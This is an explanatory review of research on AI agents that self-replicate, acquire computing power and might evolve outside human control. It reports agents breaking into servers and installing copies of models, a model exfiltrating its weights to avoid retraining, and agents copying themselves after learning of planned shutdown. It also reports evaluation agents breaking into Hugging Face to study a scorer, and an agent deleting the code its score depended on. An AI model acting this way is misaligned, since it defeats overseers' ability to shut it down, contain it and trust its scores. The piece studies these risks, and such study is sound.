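The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test separately whether an agent can obtain resources, copy out a model's weights, install a model on new machines and persist there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50% in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But this score counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that completed a task in only 7% of its attempts would have about an even chance of passing.

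AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI notes that the underlying skills have improved only in controlled, simplified environments. An agent that scores well on each step of replication may also still fail at the whole task. If replication took four steps and an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts, assuming it couldn't retry failed steps.

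### Copies that make further copies

The Fudan agents had permission to use the second machine, but Air and colleagues at Palisade Research required their agents to break into one. Each target was a web server on an isolated network, with one deliberate security flaw and no additional defences. In the prompt, the researchers named the target and told the agent to gain access and install a complete copy of the model and scaffold.

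The Qwen models installed their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The success rates below exclude runs that ended with the model refusing the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
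| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Breaking into the target was often easier than copying. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and produced 29 working copies, so nearly all the improvement between the two models was in copying. But the targets were easy to break into, and a better-defended server might have stopped many of these runs earlier.

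Air and colleagues tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was running successfully, then started new runs from these machines against a second target, and later a third. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the first target, 9% for the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6% for the third (6 of 94). Each target had a different flaw, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. At the third target's rate, an agent would need about 16 attempts on average to make one working copy.

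The researchers kept the saved machines as an archive, so after a failed attempt they could start again from the same successful copy in the same condition.

In a separate experiment, nobody intervened between copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each agent passed on the model, the scaffold and the original prompt, then started its successor. But people had rented the four servers, planted the flaws and configured each machine so that the target's name led to the next one. This was also only one chain, and if each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the container tests, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three.

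#### A population on a closed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Many copies could spread at once, whereas each agent in the Palisade chain had one target. The worm used an open-weight model to work out how to enter each machine. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws, in 15 runs of seven days each, and did not intervene.

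On average, the Toronto agents gained control of 23.1 machines and copied themselves to 20.4 of them, or about 88%. In Palisade's first test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself to a machine it controlled in 9 of 30 cases. The Toronto agents had several advantages, including ready-made tools for transferring and installing their files, and a week to keep trying. Their longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

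Some of their copies also lacked the base model. Machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU) received both the model and the scaffold, while weaker machines received only the scaffold and sent their queries to a copy that had the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the population has no single point of failure, since several machines can hold the model. But a copy without the model would stop working if it couldn't reach any machine that had it, so cleaning one GPU machine might disable several copies.

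The agents also exploited three flaws that became public only after their model's training had ended, because they could read the published security notices. An agent that can look up new information may cope with some changes in conditions even if it passes on an exact copy of itself, so the earlier argument that locked copies can't adapt may not fully apply to it. A population of such agents might need less evolution to survive than one of fixed programs.

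### Where the computing power came from

An agent needs somewhere to put a copy of itself. In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set out a threat model called "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Tests since then have measured whether agents can acquire resources more than whether they can evade shutdown. Researchers at Fudan gave the agent a machine, while the agents in the Palisade and Toronto tests took over machines that researchers had prepared for them.

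None of these agents had to pay for a server. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for the smaller Qwen3.6 models costs $1–2 an hour, so an agent paying for its own hardware would need to earn at least $24–48 a day for each copy. Stolen computing power costs the agent nothing, but the owner can take it back at any time.

How quickly owners remove copies could determine whether a lineage grows. Suppose a copy attacks one new machine an hour and succeeds in 6.4% of its attempts, as in Palisade's third set of runs. It would produce a successor about every 16 hours. The population would shrink if owners removed each copy after 12 hours on average, and grow if they took several days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests.

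However, this calculation assumes there is always another suitable machine to attack. The researchers told the Palisade agents where the next target was, and every target had a powerful GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication on the real internet is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. An agent might go unnoticed in places where people work with AI models, because large transfers are routine there, but this limits the number of places it could use.

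#### Anthropic's tests with cheap devices

One possible way around the shortage of GPU servers is to combine many weak machines. Anthropic published experiments with this approach on 12 October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. In a separate experiment on a virtual network, one model managed the spread of another to all eight available machines in four out of five tests. Neither experiment tested whether a model could be spread to strangers' cheap devices and run across them.

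Anthropic also tested how much of the process different models could complete. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

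Anthropic forecasts that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. It expects the first such agents to spread slowly, on poorly secured devices. The company says its expectation of a future with some agents outside human control "goes beyond our experiments", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*.

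Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned, because an AI system that spread without relying on a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it was reasonable to consider the scenario but not to treat it as a prediction, since nobody knows how likely it is.

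Anthropic's forecast is about what models will be able to do. Whether a population of agents would last also depends on how many suitable devices it could find and how soon people removed the agents from them, and a trend in model ability isn't enough to predict either.

### What the copies inherited

In all of these replication tests, the agents copied themselves because researchers had told them to. AISI has found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. In some experiments designed to provoke the behaviour, however, models have copied themselves without explicit instruction. Pan and colleagues describe agents that did so after discovering, during another task, that people planned to shut them down. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model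 then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

For a lineage to continue, the copies must also have some reason to replicate. The Fudan agents received their instruction to replicate as a message and passed on only a model and a scaffold. The resulting copy worked, but it had no instruction to replicate and waited for someone to give it a task, so most such lineages would presumably end after one generation. In Palisade's four-server chain, the agents also passed on the prompt, which included the instruction to replicate.

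In the runs with Claude and GPT models, successors also did not inherit the base model of the agent that installed them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a weaker model. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs on the first target, while Qwen succeeded in 19%. Opus's skill would increase the number of its immediate successors, but they would not inherit that skill, so its 81% success rate can't be used as the growth rate of a lineage. The same problem applies to Anthropic's test in which one model spread another.

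Even an agent that installs its own model may not pass on changes to its weights. In some Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of transferring them from its own machine. The result is the same unless the agent has modified its weights, in which case its successor would start with the published version, without the modifications.

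#### Differences without selection

The copies in these tests were not all identical. Air and colleagues report that agents used different folders, start-up scripts and configuration formats. These differences could matter if, for example, only some start-up scripts recovered from a crash. The next agent in a chain inherited the set-up along with the machine. But the researchers reported success rates by model and target, not by set-up, so it is unclear whether these differences affected how many further copies an agent made.

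The prompt may be a more promising source of heritable differences. Across the 22 versions tested, whether the Qwen models refused depended partly on how the prompt described the task. An agent that refuses leaves no copies, so if agents passed on different prompts, the versions that led to fewer refusals would spread. This selection could not happen in most runs because the researchers supplied the prompt at each step.

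The Toronto network came closest to letting copies compete, because many ran at once on only 33 machines. But all the copies descended from one agent, and Guan and colleagues measured how far the whole population spread, not whether some inherited variants did better than others. A copy in a well-connected part of the network might leave more successors than one at a dead end, but that would be because of its location.

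| Test | Who did the copying | What the copy received | Heritable differences | Selection between variants | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The agent | Base model and scaffold | Not measured | None | Researchers gave access |
| RepliBench | The agent, as separate tasks | No complete copy | None | None | A separate task |
| Air and colleagues | The agent | Base model and scaffold, plus the prompt in the four-server chain | Set-ups varied, but nobody measured the effect | None | Test machines it broke into |
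| Guan and colleagues | The agent, with special tools | Scaffold, plus the base model on GPU machines | Not measured | Not measured | Test machines it broke into |
| Anthropic's virtual network | One model, on behalf of another | A different base model | None reported | None reported | Machines in the test network |

The agents in the Fudan and Palisade tests also checked whether their copies responded, which is a simple viability test. They therefore carried out more of the evolutionary loop than agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do, but they did not deliberately change their own code. If every copy has the same model, scaffold and prompt, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, however quickly the population grows.

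These tests show that agents can copy themselves, but not that they evolve. To show evolution, researchers would have to start with agents that differ in a trait their copies inherit, then count the descendants of each type, much as Wilke and colleagues did with digital organisms.

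## Agents that must earn their keep in open environments

In a few public experiments, agents have had to bring in money, and those that brought in enough have had offspring. Most of these experiments run on blockchains, which are shared records of payments and programs that many independent computers maintain. A program can hold money on a blockchain because doing so requires only a cryptographic key, not a name or a bank account. The record is public, so outsiders can check how long an agent lasted and how much it received.

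### A forerunner that sold pictures

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes agents that ran in 2022 and contain no language model. Each agent is a smart contract, a small program on the Ethereum blockchain, with a short "genome" that determines a branching picture. The agent earns ether, Ethereum's currency, by selling tokens that certify ownership of its picture. Once it has saved enough, it copies itself with a mutated genome, which gives the copy a different picture and different behaviour. Agents with popular pictures should therefore produce the most copies.

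The population grew to 225 agents on Rinkeby, a test network where ether had no market value. The experiment showed that the system worked, but it did not show that people would pay enough to keep it running.

Besides buyers, the agents needed people to trigger their copying, because a contract on Ethereum can't start an action by itself. The agent paid the caller more ether than the call had cost. Each copy stored only its own genome and relied on a single shared contract for the selling and copying code. This shared code never mutated, much as the base model stays fixed in most agent-evolution systems.

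### Spore.fun

Spore.fun used language-model agents and real money. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing power, launched it in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months for *Spore in the Wild*. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and held two interviews with core developers.

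A new agent issues a meme coin, a token that people buy mostly to speculate, and opens an account on the social network X to promote it. The coin's proceeds pay for the agent's computing power. The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that stops even the machine's owner from reading the agent's keys. If the token's price multiplied by the total number of tokens reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. If it misses this threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, it destroys itself and its remaining money goes into a common treasury. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) gives slightly different rules, in which a successful agent has two children and an agent dies if its token's value falls below a certain level.

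A child is designed to inherit its parent's settings with some random changes, for example to how often it posts or how it phrases prompts. Every agent uses the same language model.

| Generation | Agents | Average offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the original) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 (Adam and Eve) | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent survived, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a token worth $1.1 million in total. Its success may have been partly due to being first, an advantage its descendants could not have. Hu and Rong acknowledge that a run of five generations did not demonstrate open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new forms that they had hoped to find.

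#### Did inherited traits matter?

Agents in Spore.fun left different numbers of offspring, but this is selection in the useful sense only if inherited differences caused it. Speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had had time to do much. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" then. An agent born after it cooled would have had more trouble reaching $500,000, whatever its settings. Hu and Rong consider hype a stronger influence on fitness than any trait in the agents' original design.

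In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between settings and number of offspring may have been close to zero. Hu and Rong report births by generation, not by inherited setting, and 14 agents would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A control like the one in Bedau's grid world would have helped, such as launching some agents with randomly shuffled settings at the same time as the others to see whether the shuffled agents did worse.

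Selection had variation to act on. Adam and Eve had identical code, but each stored its own conversations on X in memory, and within about two weeks their posts had diverged. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam rejected any human-interaction features, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute these differences to the model's random outputs and the agents' different memories, not to real preferences. Memory also made the agents easy to manipulate, since trolls could repeat an insult until an agent started using it.

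Tong turned the agents' posts into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants were to launch their tokens without protection from predatory traders, and Eve's were to accept human proposals and set aside fixed shares of their money as reserves. The difference might have made a good test if the agents had written the rules themselves and both lines had not died out by May.

#### People in the loop

Humans designed some of the variation among Spore.fun's agents, although the project's motto was "AI must be created only by AI". Chaffer and colleagues explain that people who held a parent agent's tokens voted on proposals that determined its children's characteristics and purpose.

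Human programmers also added defenses against "snipers". These were trading bots or people who watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up a child's tokens the moment they appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The first fix spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained. The next fix created candidates in several random phases, abandoned any with suspicious early trading, and published a token's address only once the buying looked normal.

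Hu and Rong describe these fixes as an evolutionary adaptation and compare the contest with the arms races in Tierra. But in Tierra, resistant hosts arose by mutation and outbred the others, whereas Spore.fun's developers noticed the problem and wrote a patch. Hu and Rong say that such interventions were crucial to the survival of later generations, so the lineage might have ended even sooner without them. They also write that snipers wiped out Generation 1, which may refer to the first attempts to launch offspring, since the original agent was still alive in May.

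The agents' main resource was human attention. About 95% of the original agent's posts were replies to other accounts, which makes sense if an agent's income depends on being noticed. Relying on attention also gave X some control over the agents, because X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend bots that it considers manipulative. The developers also had a kill switch, so they could still stop the agents even though the agents ran on a sealed processor.

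Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Conversable Complexity* that selection pressure on populations of language-model agents could come from markets, users and other agents instead of a predefined fitness measure. Spore.fun only partly did this. Traders set the price of each token, but the developers chose the threshold it had to reach and the deadline. An agent whose token was worth $400,000 might have been able to pay its bills for years, so it would have continued under survival fitness, but Spore.fun's rules would have destroyed it for missing the target. Biologists disagree about whether separate choices by many people, like those of these traders, count as natural selection.

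### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project that its creator, Sigil Wen, was promoting in February 2026, has no such target. According to its documentation, an agent runs for as long as it can pay for computing power and stops when its balance reaches zero. As money runs low, it switches to a cheaper language model and drops non-essential tasks. When money is nearly gone, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income.

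Under this arrangement, an agent's base model depends on its income, whereas every agent in a Darwin Gödel Machine run used the same one. A cheaper model might help an agent get through a bad week, but it might also make the agent less able to earn, so a small loss could lead to a larger one.

An Automaton agent can edit its own code and install new tools while it runs. If it does well, it can start another agent, put money in the new agent's wallet and write its first prompt. The new agent must then pay its own bills. These abilities cover more of the evolutionary loop than those of Spore.fun's agents, because an Automaton agent can write changes to its code as well as inherit them.

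The design also includes a "constitution" that agents can't edit and every child agent inherits. It forbids harm, deception and theft, even when an agent would otherwise run out of money. The agent's human creator can inspect every change to its code. But since the software is open source, someone could remove these rules from their own copy. If dishonest work paid better, agents without the rules might multiply faster than agents with them.

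#### Claims and evidence

This is how Automaton is supposed to work. In its documentation, Conway Research calls it the first AI that can earn its own existence and says that selection pressure determines which lineages survive, but gives no figures for income, survival or births. There appear to be no independent figures either.

Wen's statements about the project make such a count more necessary. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports his claim that thousands of agents were already running. He was also buying server credits for them, $1,000 at a time, which they used up within minutes, and had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked. If Wen was paying for much of the computing power, the number of running agents is weak evidence of how many could have paid for themselves. The agents also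 checked the project's web page for new versions and decided whether to install them, so some improvements would have come from human programmers rather than the agents' own edits, as in Spore.fun.

At least one report, Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, presents itself as the account of an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours. That is less than ten days, and nobody seems to have verified the account. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, suggested testing the idea in controlled settings, which would also allow comparisons between agents that inherited different code.

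EvoMap is a network in which agents publish "assets" for one another to reuse, with incentives meant to spread the good ones. Ye et al. (2026) independently studied 128,000 agents and 1.5 million assets and found that 98% of the assets were never reused. Assets aren't agents, but an asset that is never copied also has a fitness of zero, so a large and busy network may contain very little evolution.

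### Paying the bills

How much an agent would have to earn depends on how it works. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the language model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its developer says can run for about $1 an hour. An agent that earned $200 a week and ran this model around the clock would have about $32 left for its other costs, so one slow week could put it in debt.

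To reproduce, an agent needs a surplus, because a new copy costs money before it earns any. Qu and colleagues add a second condition for a lineage to last:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

For a lineage of agents to grow, new working copies must appear faster than existing ones are lost. A growing lineage that starts with one agent can still die out by chance. If copying and removal happen independently and at constant rates, the probability of extinction is the removal rate divided by the copying rate (λ_takedown / λ_spawn), or 50% when copies appear twice as fast as they disappear.

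Qu and colleagues think agents that meet both conditions and adapt to changing circumstances are possible in the near term, but acknowledge the "current absence of fully self-sovereign agents". They note that earlier blockchain agents, including Spore.fun's, mostly depended on a single source of income, usually meme coins. They also point to the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, where leading agents in 2025 completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer agents may well do better. *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents in the open world, still reports only "partial resource coupling".

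Developers might also take a share of what the agents earn. Qu and colleagues expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents, because the income gives developers a reason to build the system. But money that goes to the developer can't pay for copies of the agents. If agents could edit the code that makes these payments, selection would favour descendants that stopped making them.

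#### An agent that was good at its work

The clearest figures on a single agent come from a Manifund grant application, *Can an AI agent pay for itself*. In August 2026, the applicant gave an agent a server and a wallet containing 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, and told it to pay for itself. A month later, the wallet held 22.61 USDC. The agent had earned $1.11, while the server had cost roughly $300, based on the applicant's estimate of about $10 a day.

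The agent made 50 submissions for bounties, which are prizes that people offer for completing a task, and none were rejected. It came first twice, once against 128 people. Poor work was therefore not its main problem, and it would have looked very successful on a benchmark built from those tasks. But all of its income came from these bounties, and it never sold anything to a customer.

The applicant also looked for customers among other agents. A registry of services that agents can buy automatically had 15,155 listings, which together sold about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68% of those sales, and the median listing made two cents a month. Another marketplace listed 290 agents offering their work but had never recorded a contract. At that time, a rogue lineage could hardly have supported itself by trading with other agents. It would have needed people to pay it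 or some way of getting resources without paying.

These figures cover only one agent and come from an applicant for funding to continue the project, who notes that a better agent might have done better. Still, the case shows how much benchmark fitness and survival fitness can differ. The agent performed well by the standards of the people judging its work, but without a sponsor it would have lost its server within three days.

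Running out of money need not be final, however. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by adding money, even decades later. The blockchain would then serve as an archive that nobody had to maintain for the lineage. But someone would have to want the agent back, and the language model it used might no longer be available.

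### What malware adds

Few people were trying to delete the agents in these experiments, but people have been trying to remove computer viruses and worms since the 1980s. Viruses and worms are therefore the longest record of software under pressure from removal. A worm uses computing power that other people pay for and lasts only where nobody has removed it, so it has survival fitness in a fairly pure form. However, human authors have usually written the changes from one version to the next.

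The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Infected machines looked for updates at 250 new web addresses a day, and security companies worked together to block them. In early 2009, the worm's creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. They had seen what the defenders were doing and responded, much as Spore.fun's developers responded to the snipers. The worm had to survive removal efforts on the open internet, but its changes came from people rather than mutation.

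Conficker remained on hundreds of thousands of machines for years after its developers stopped releasing new versions. These copies were in effect locked, like the programs in Harris's model. They lasted because many owners never updated their computers, so part of the worm's environment hardly changed. A lineage can therefore persist for a long time without adapting, although it may be confined to neglected machines.

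Since about 1990, "polymorphic" viruses have changed the appearance of their code with each copy so that antivirus software can't recognise them by a fixed pattern. The virus makes these changes using a routine that its author wrote, and what it does stays the same. In many of these viruses, a copy doesn't inherit its parent's appearance, even if that appearance fooled a scanner, so the virus gets no better at hiding over the generations.

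Language models could produce changes that matter more. In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code to avoid detection. One version was meant to replace all of its code every hour. Google's researchers considered it unfinished and found no sign that it could yet break into a victim's device or network. It also relied on a model that Google runs, so Google could cut off its source of variation. PROMPTFLUX is evidence that malware authors are trying to automate variation, but it doesn't show that rewritten copies have outlasted the originals.

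A self-rewriting program that ran its own model would avoid this dependence, but it would need more powerful machines, as the replication tests showed. Defenders may also automate their work. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release agents that work like white blood cells. The rate of removal would then change along with the agents, so past experience with malware would be a less reliable guide to it.

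### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's August 2026 account, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Because this large population acted on the real internet against its operator's wishes, it may look like an early form of rogue lineage.

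But METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. An agent running on a rented server has no scorer to study, and would gain more from learning how its provider detects unpaid accounts. Although the agents had left the bounds of the evaluation, they were still pursuing a score within it. In this respect, they resemble the Darwin Gödel Machine's Agent 114, which got a perfect score after removing the code that the scoring depended on.

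The incident also lacked the conditions for survival selection. OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for their computing power, so they could keep running without the attack. Selection would have required the 700 agents that joined to leave more successors than the roughly 500 that stayed out, because of some difference that their successors inherited. The figure of 700 measures how widely the behaviour spread and doesn't include any count of successors.

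If OpenAI had used the resulting scores to train its next model, it might have reinforced the behaviour, but that would still have been selection by score. Survival selection would have required some agents to use the break-in to obtain their own computing power, keep running after OpenAI shut down the evaluation, and pass on whatever had allowed them to do so.

The messages are more relevant to a rogue lineage than the motive, because agents that exchanged methods on this scale would not have to rely on inheritance alone. The agents in Harris's model do have to. In Spore.fun, by contrast, the developers had to distribute the defence against snipers themselves.

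## The dispute over domesticated and feral AI

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were domesticated, because OpenAI decided which agents to run and for how long. An animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control, as a rogue lineage of agents would. The researchers who have argued most about this comparison agree that feral AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether competition could make domesticated AI selfish and about how close anyone is to releasing feral AI.

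### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks argues that competition already pushes AI towards selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose a company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first agent can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general, and other companies to copy it. People are also more likely to switch off an agent they can easily do without, so agents that are hard to remove will last longer.

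Hendrycks doesn't find it useful to call these examples artificial selection, even though people make all the choices in them. A company that has to keep up with its rivals can't simply choose the safest agent, so its choice mostly reflects the competition. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

Hendrycks's main evidence is a long-term loss of transparency. IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data and became far more capable, but even their developers don't fully understand them. This shows that developers will give up some control in return for performance, but not that the systems became selfish in the everyday sense. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is much broader, and includes even an agent that doesn't know what a person is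 but takes over a task and leaves people jobless.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions apply no matter who or what does the selecting, so they also cover dog breeding. But the prediction of selfishness depends on blind selection, which nobody guides. Dog breeders produced meek, obedient animals by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. Under domestication, the outcome depends on what the breeders want, which isn't always a safe animal. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

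Competition can also favour safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because regulators investigated accidents and customers avoided dangerous airlines. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing and led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

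However, an airline can't hide a crash, whereas a company may never find out that its agent broke the law. Competition would therefore tend to remove the failures that customers and regulators notice, and might reward those that go unnoticed.

Boudry and Friederich think the argument that an agent could deceive the people who select it risks being circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. The Avida programs that evolved to behave differently during Charles Ofria's test are a counterexample, because they had no motives to hide. But Boudry and Friederich also say a Darwinian account of deception must explain how deception could build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Ofria's programs got past his improved test, but nobody has shown a comparable history for language models.

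### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich base their argument on a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. His "Darwinian spaces" compare populations with the standard cases in biology along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smooth the fitness landscape is (how often a small change has only a small effect), and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply without mutating.

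Boudry and Friederich add two ways in which AI is unusual. AI systems can take features from many sources besides their parents, and intelligent designers can guide both variation and selection. The table applies these dimensions to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Tierra and a rogue lineage. The entries for the rogue lineage are guesses.

| Dimension | DGM | Tierra | Rogue lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
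| Accuracy of copying | Exact, apart from the edit | Occasional random errors | Exact, unless the agent edits its copy or installs another model |
| Smoothness | Low, as about half of the edited agents could no longer edit code | Higher, because Ray designed the language to tolerate mutation | Probably low |
| Success due to own features | High, since agents face the same benchmark | Fairly high, though neighbours matter | Lower if location and timing matter a lot |
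| Inheritance from parents only | Yes | Almost always | Probably not, since agents can exchange methods |
| Source of variation | Design by a language model | Chance | Mostly design by a language model |
| Guidance of selection | People set the criterion | None, within rules that Ray wrote | None |

A rogue lineage would therefore be less Darwinian than Tierra in most respects. But Boudry and Friederich think that who guides selection matters more than who guides variation. The lineage would resemble Tierra in who guides selection, so designed mutations would not make it any tamer.

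They also suggest that intelligent agents outside human control might plan their own evolution, so selection would still not be blind. This seems right for a single AI system with no rivals and secure resources. But if several lineages competed for servers, each could plan its descendants carefully and still disappear if the plan was bad. The plans that survived would be those that kept agents running, whatever the agents that made them had intended.

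### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI that some current research is "edging closer" to the ecosystem setting. In his reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes the DGM as their most innovative example because its open-ended search improves the agents' ability to write code as well as their benchmark scores. But he argues that people chose both benchmarks and that the scores largely determine which agents reproduce. No DGM agent has reproduced on its own outside the laboratory.

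Both descriptions of the DGM are accurate, but they cover different aspects of it. Its agents took over part of producing variation, which is a step towards independence, but they gained no control over selection, copying or computing power. A future system could rewrite itself much more extensively and still stop running when the researchers stopped paying for it.

The April paper predicts that AI in the ecosystem setting will be selfish by default. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, its authors give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. They add that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need, because AI and humanity share many of the same ones. A lineage could therefore do harm without hostility, although the amount of harm would depend on how large it grew.

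#### Imperfect control

The same authors warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for agents that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees and notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

Suppose a rogue population would triple each generation without interference, and security teams remove 90% of ordinary copies before they reproduce. The ordinary population would then shrink to 30% of its size each generation. A rare variant that escapes removal half the time would grow by 50% each generation and soon replace the rest.

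But imperfect control can still work. If the teams could also remove 70% of the new variant, its growth factor would be 0.9 and it would die out too. In this example, removing more than two thirds of every variant is enough. Removing copies quickly also leaves the population less time to produce a variant that evades removal. The release's demand for "absolute and complete" human control over reproduction makes sense for preventing escape, but a lower standard might be enough to end a lineage that had already escaped.

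#### Rare failures and deception

Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply to Boudry that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. As AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their behaviour, or "phenotype", and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. The DGM tested its strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. If an agent did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks on average, a 200-task test would have only a 2% chance of revealing it. Over 10,000 tasks for customers, the agent would have a 63% chance of doing it at least once.

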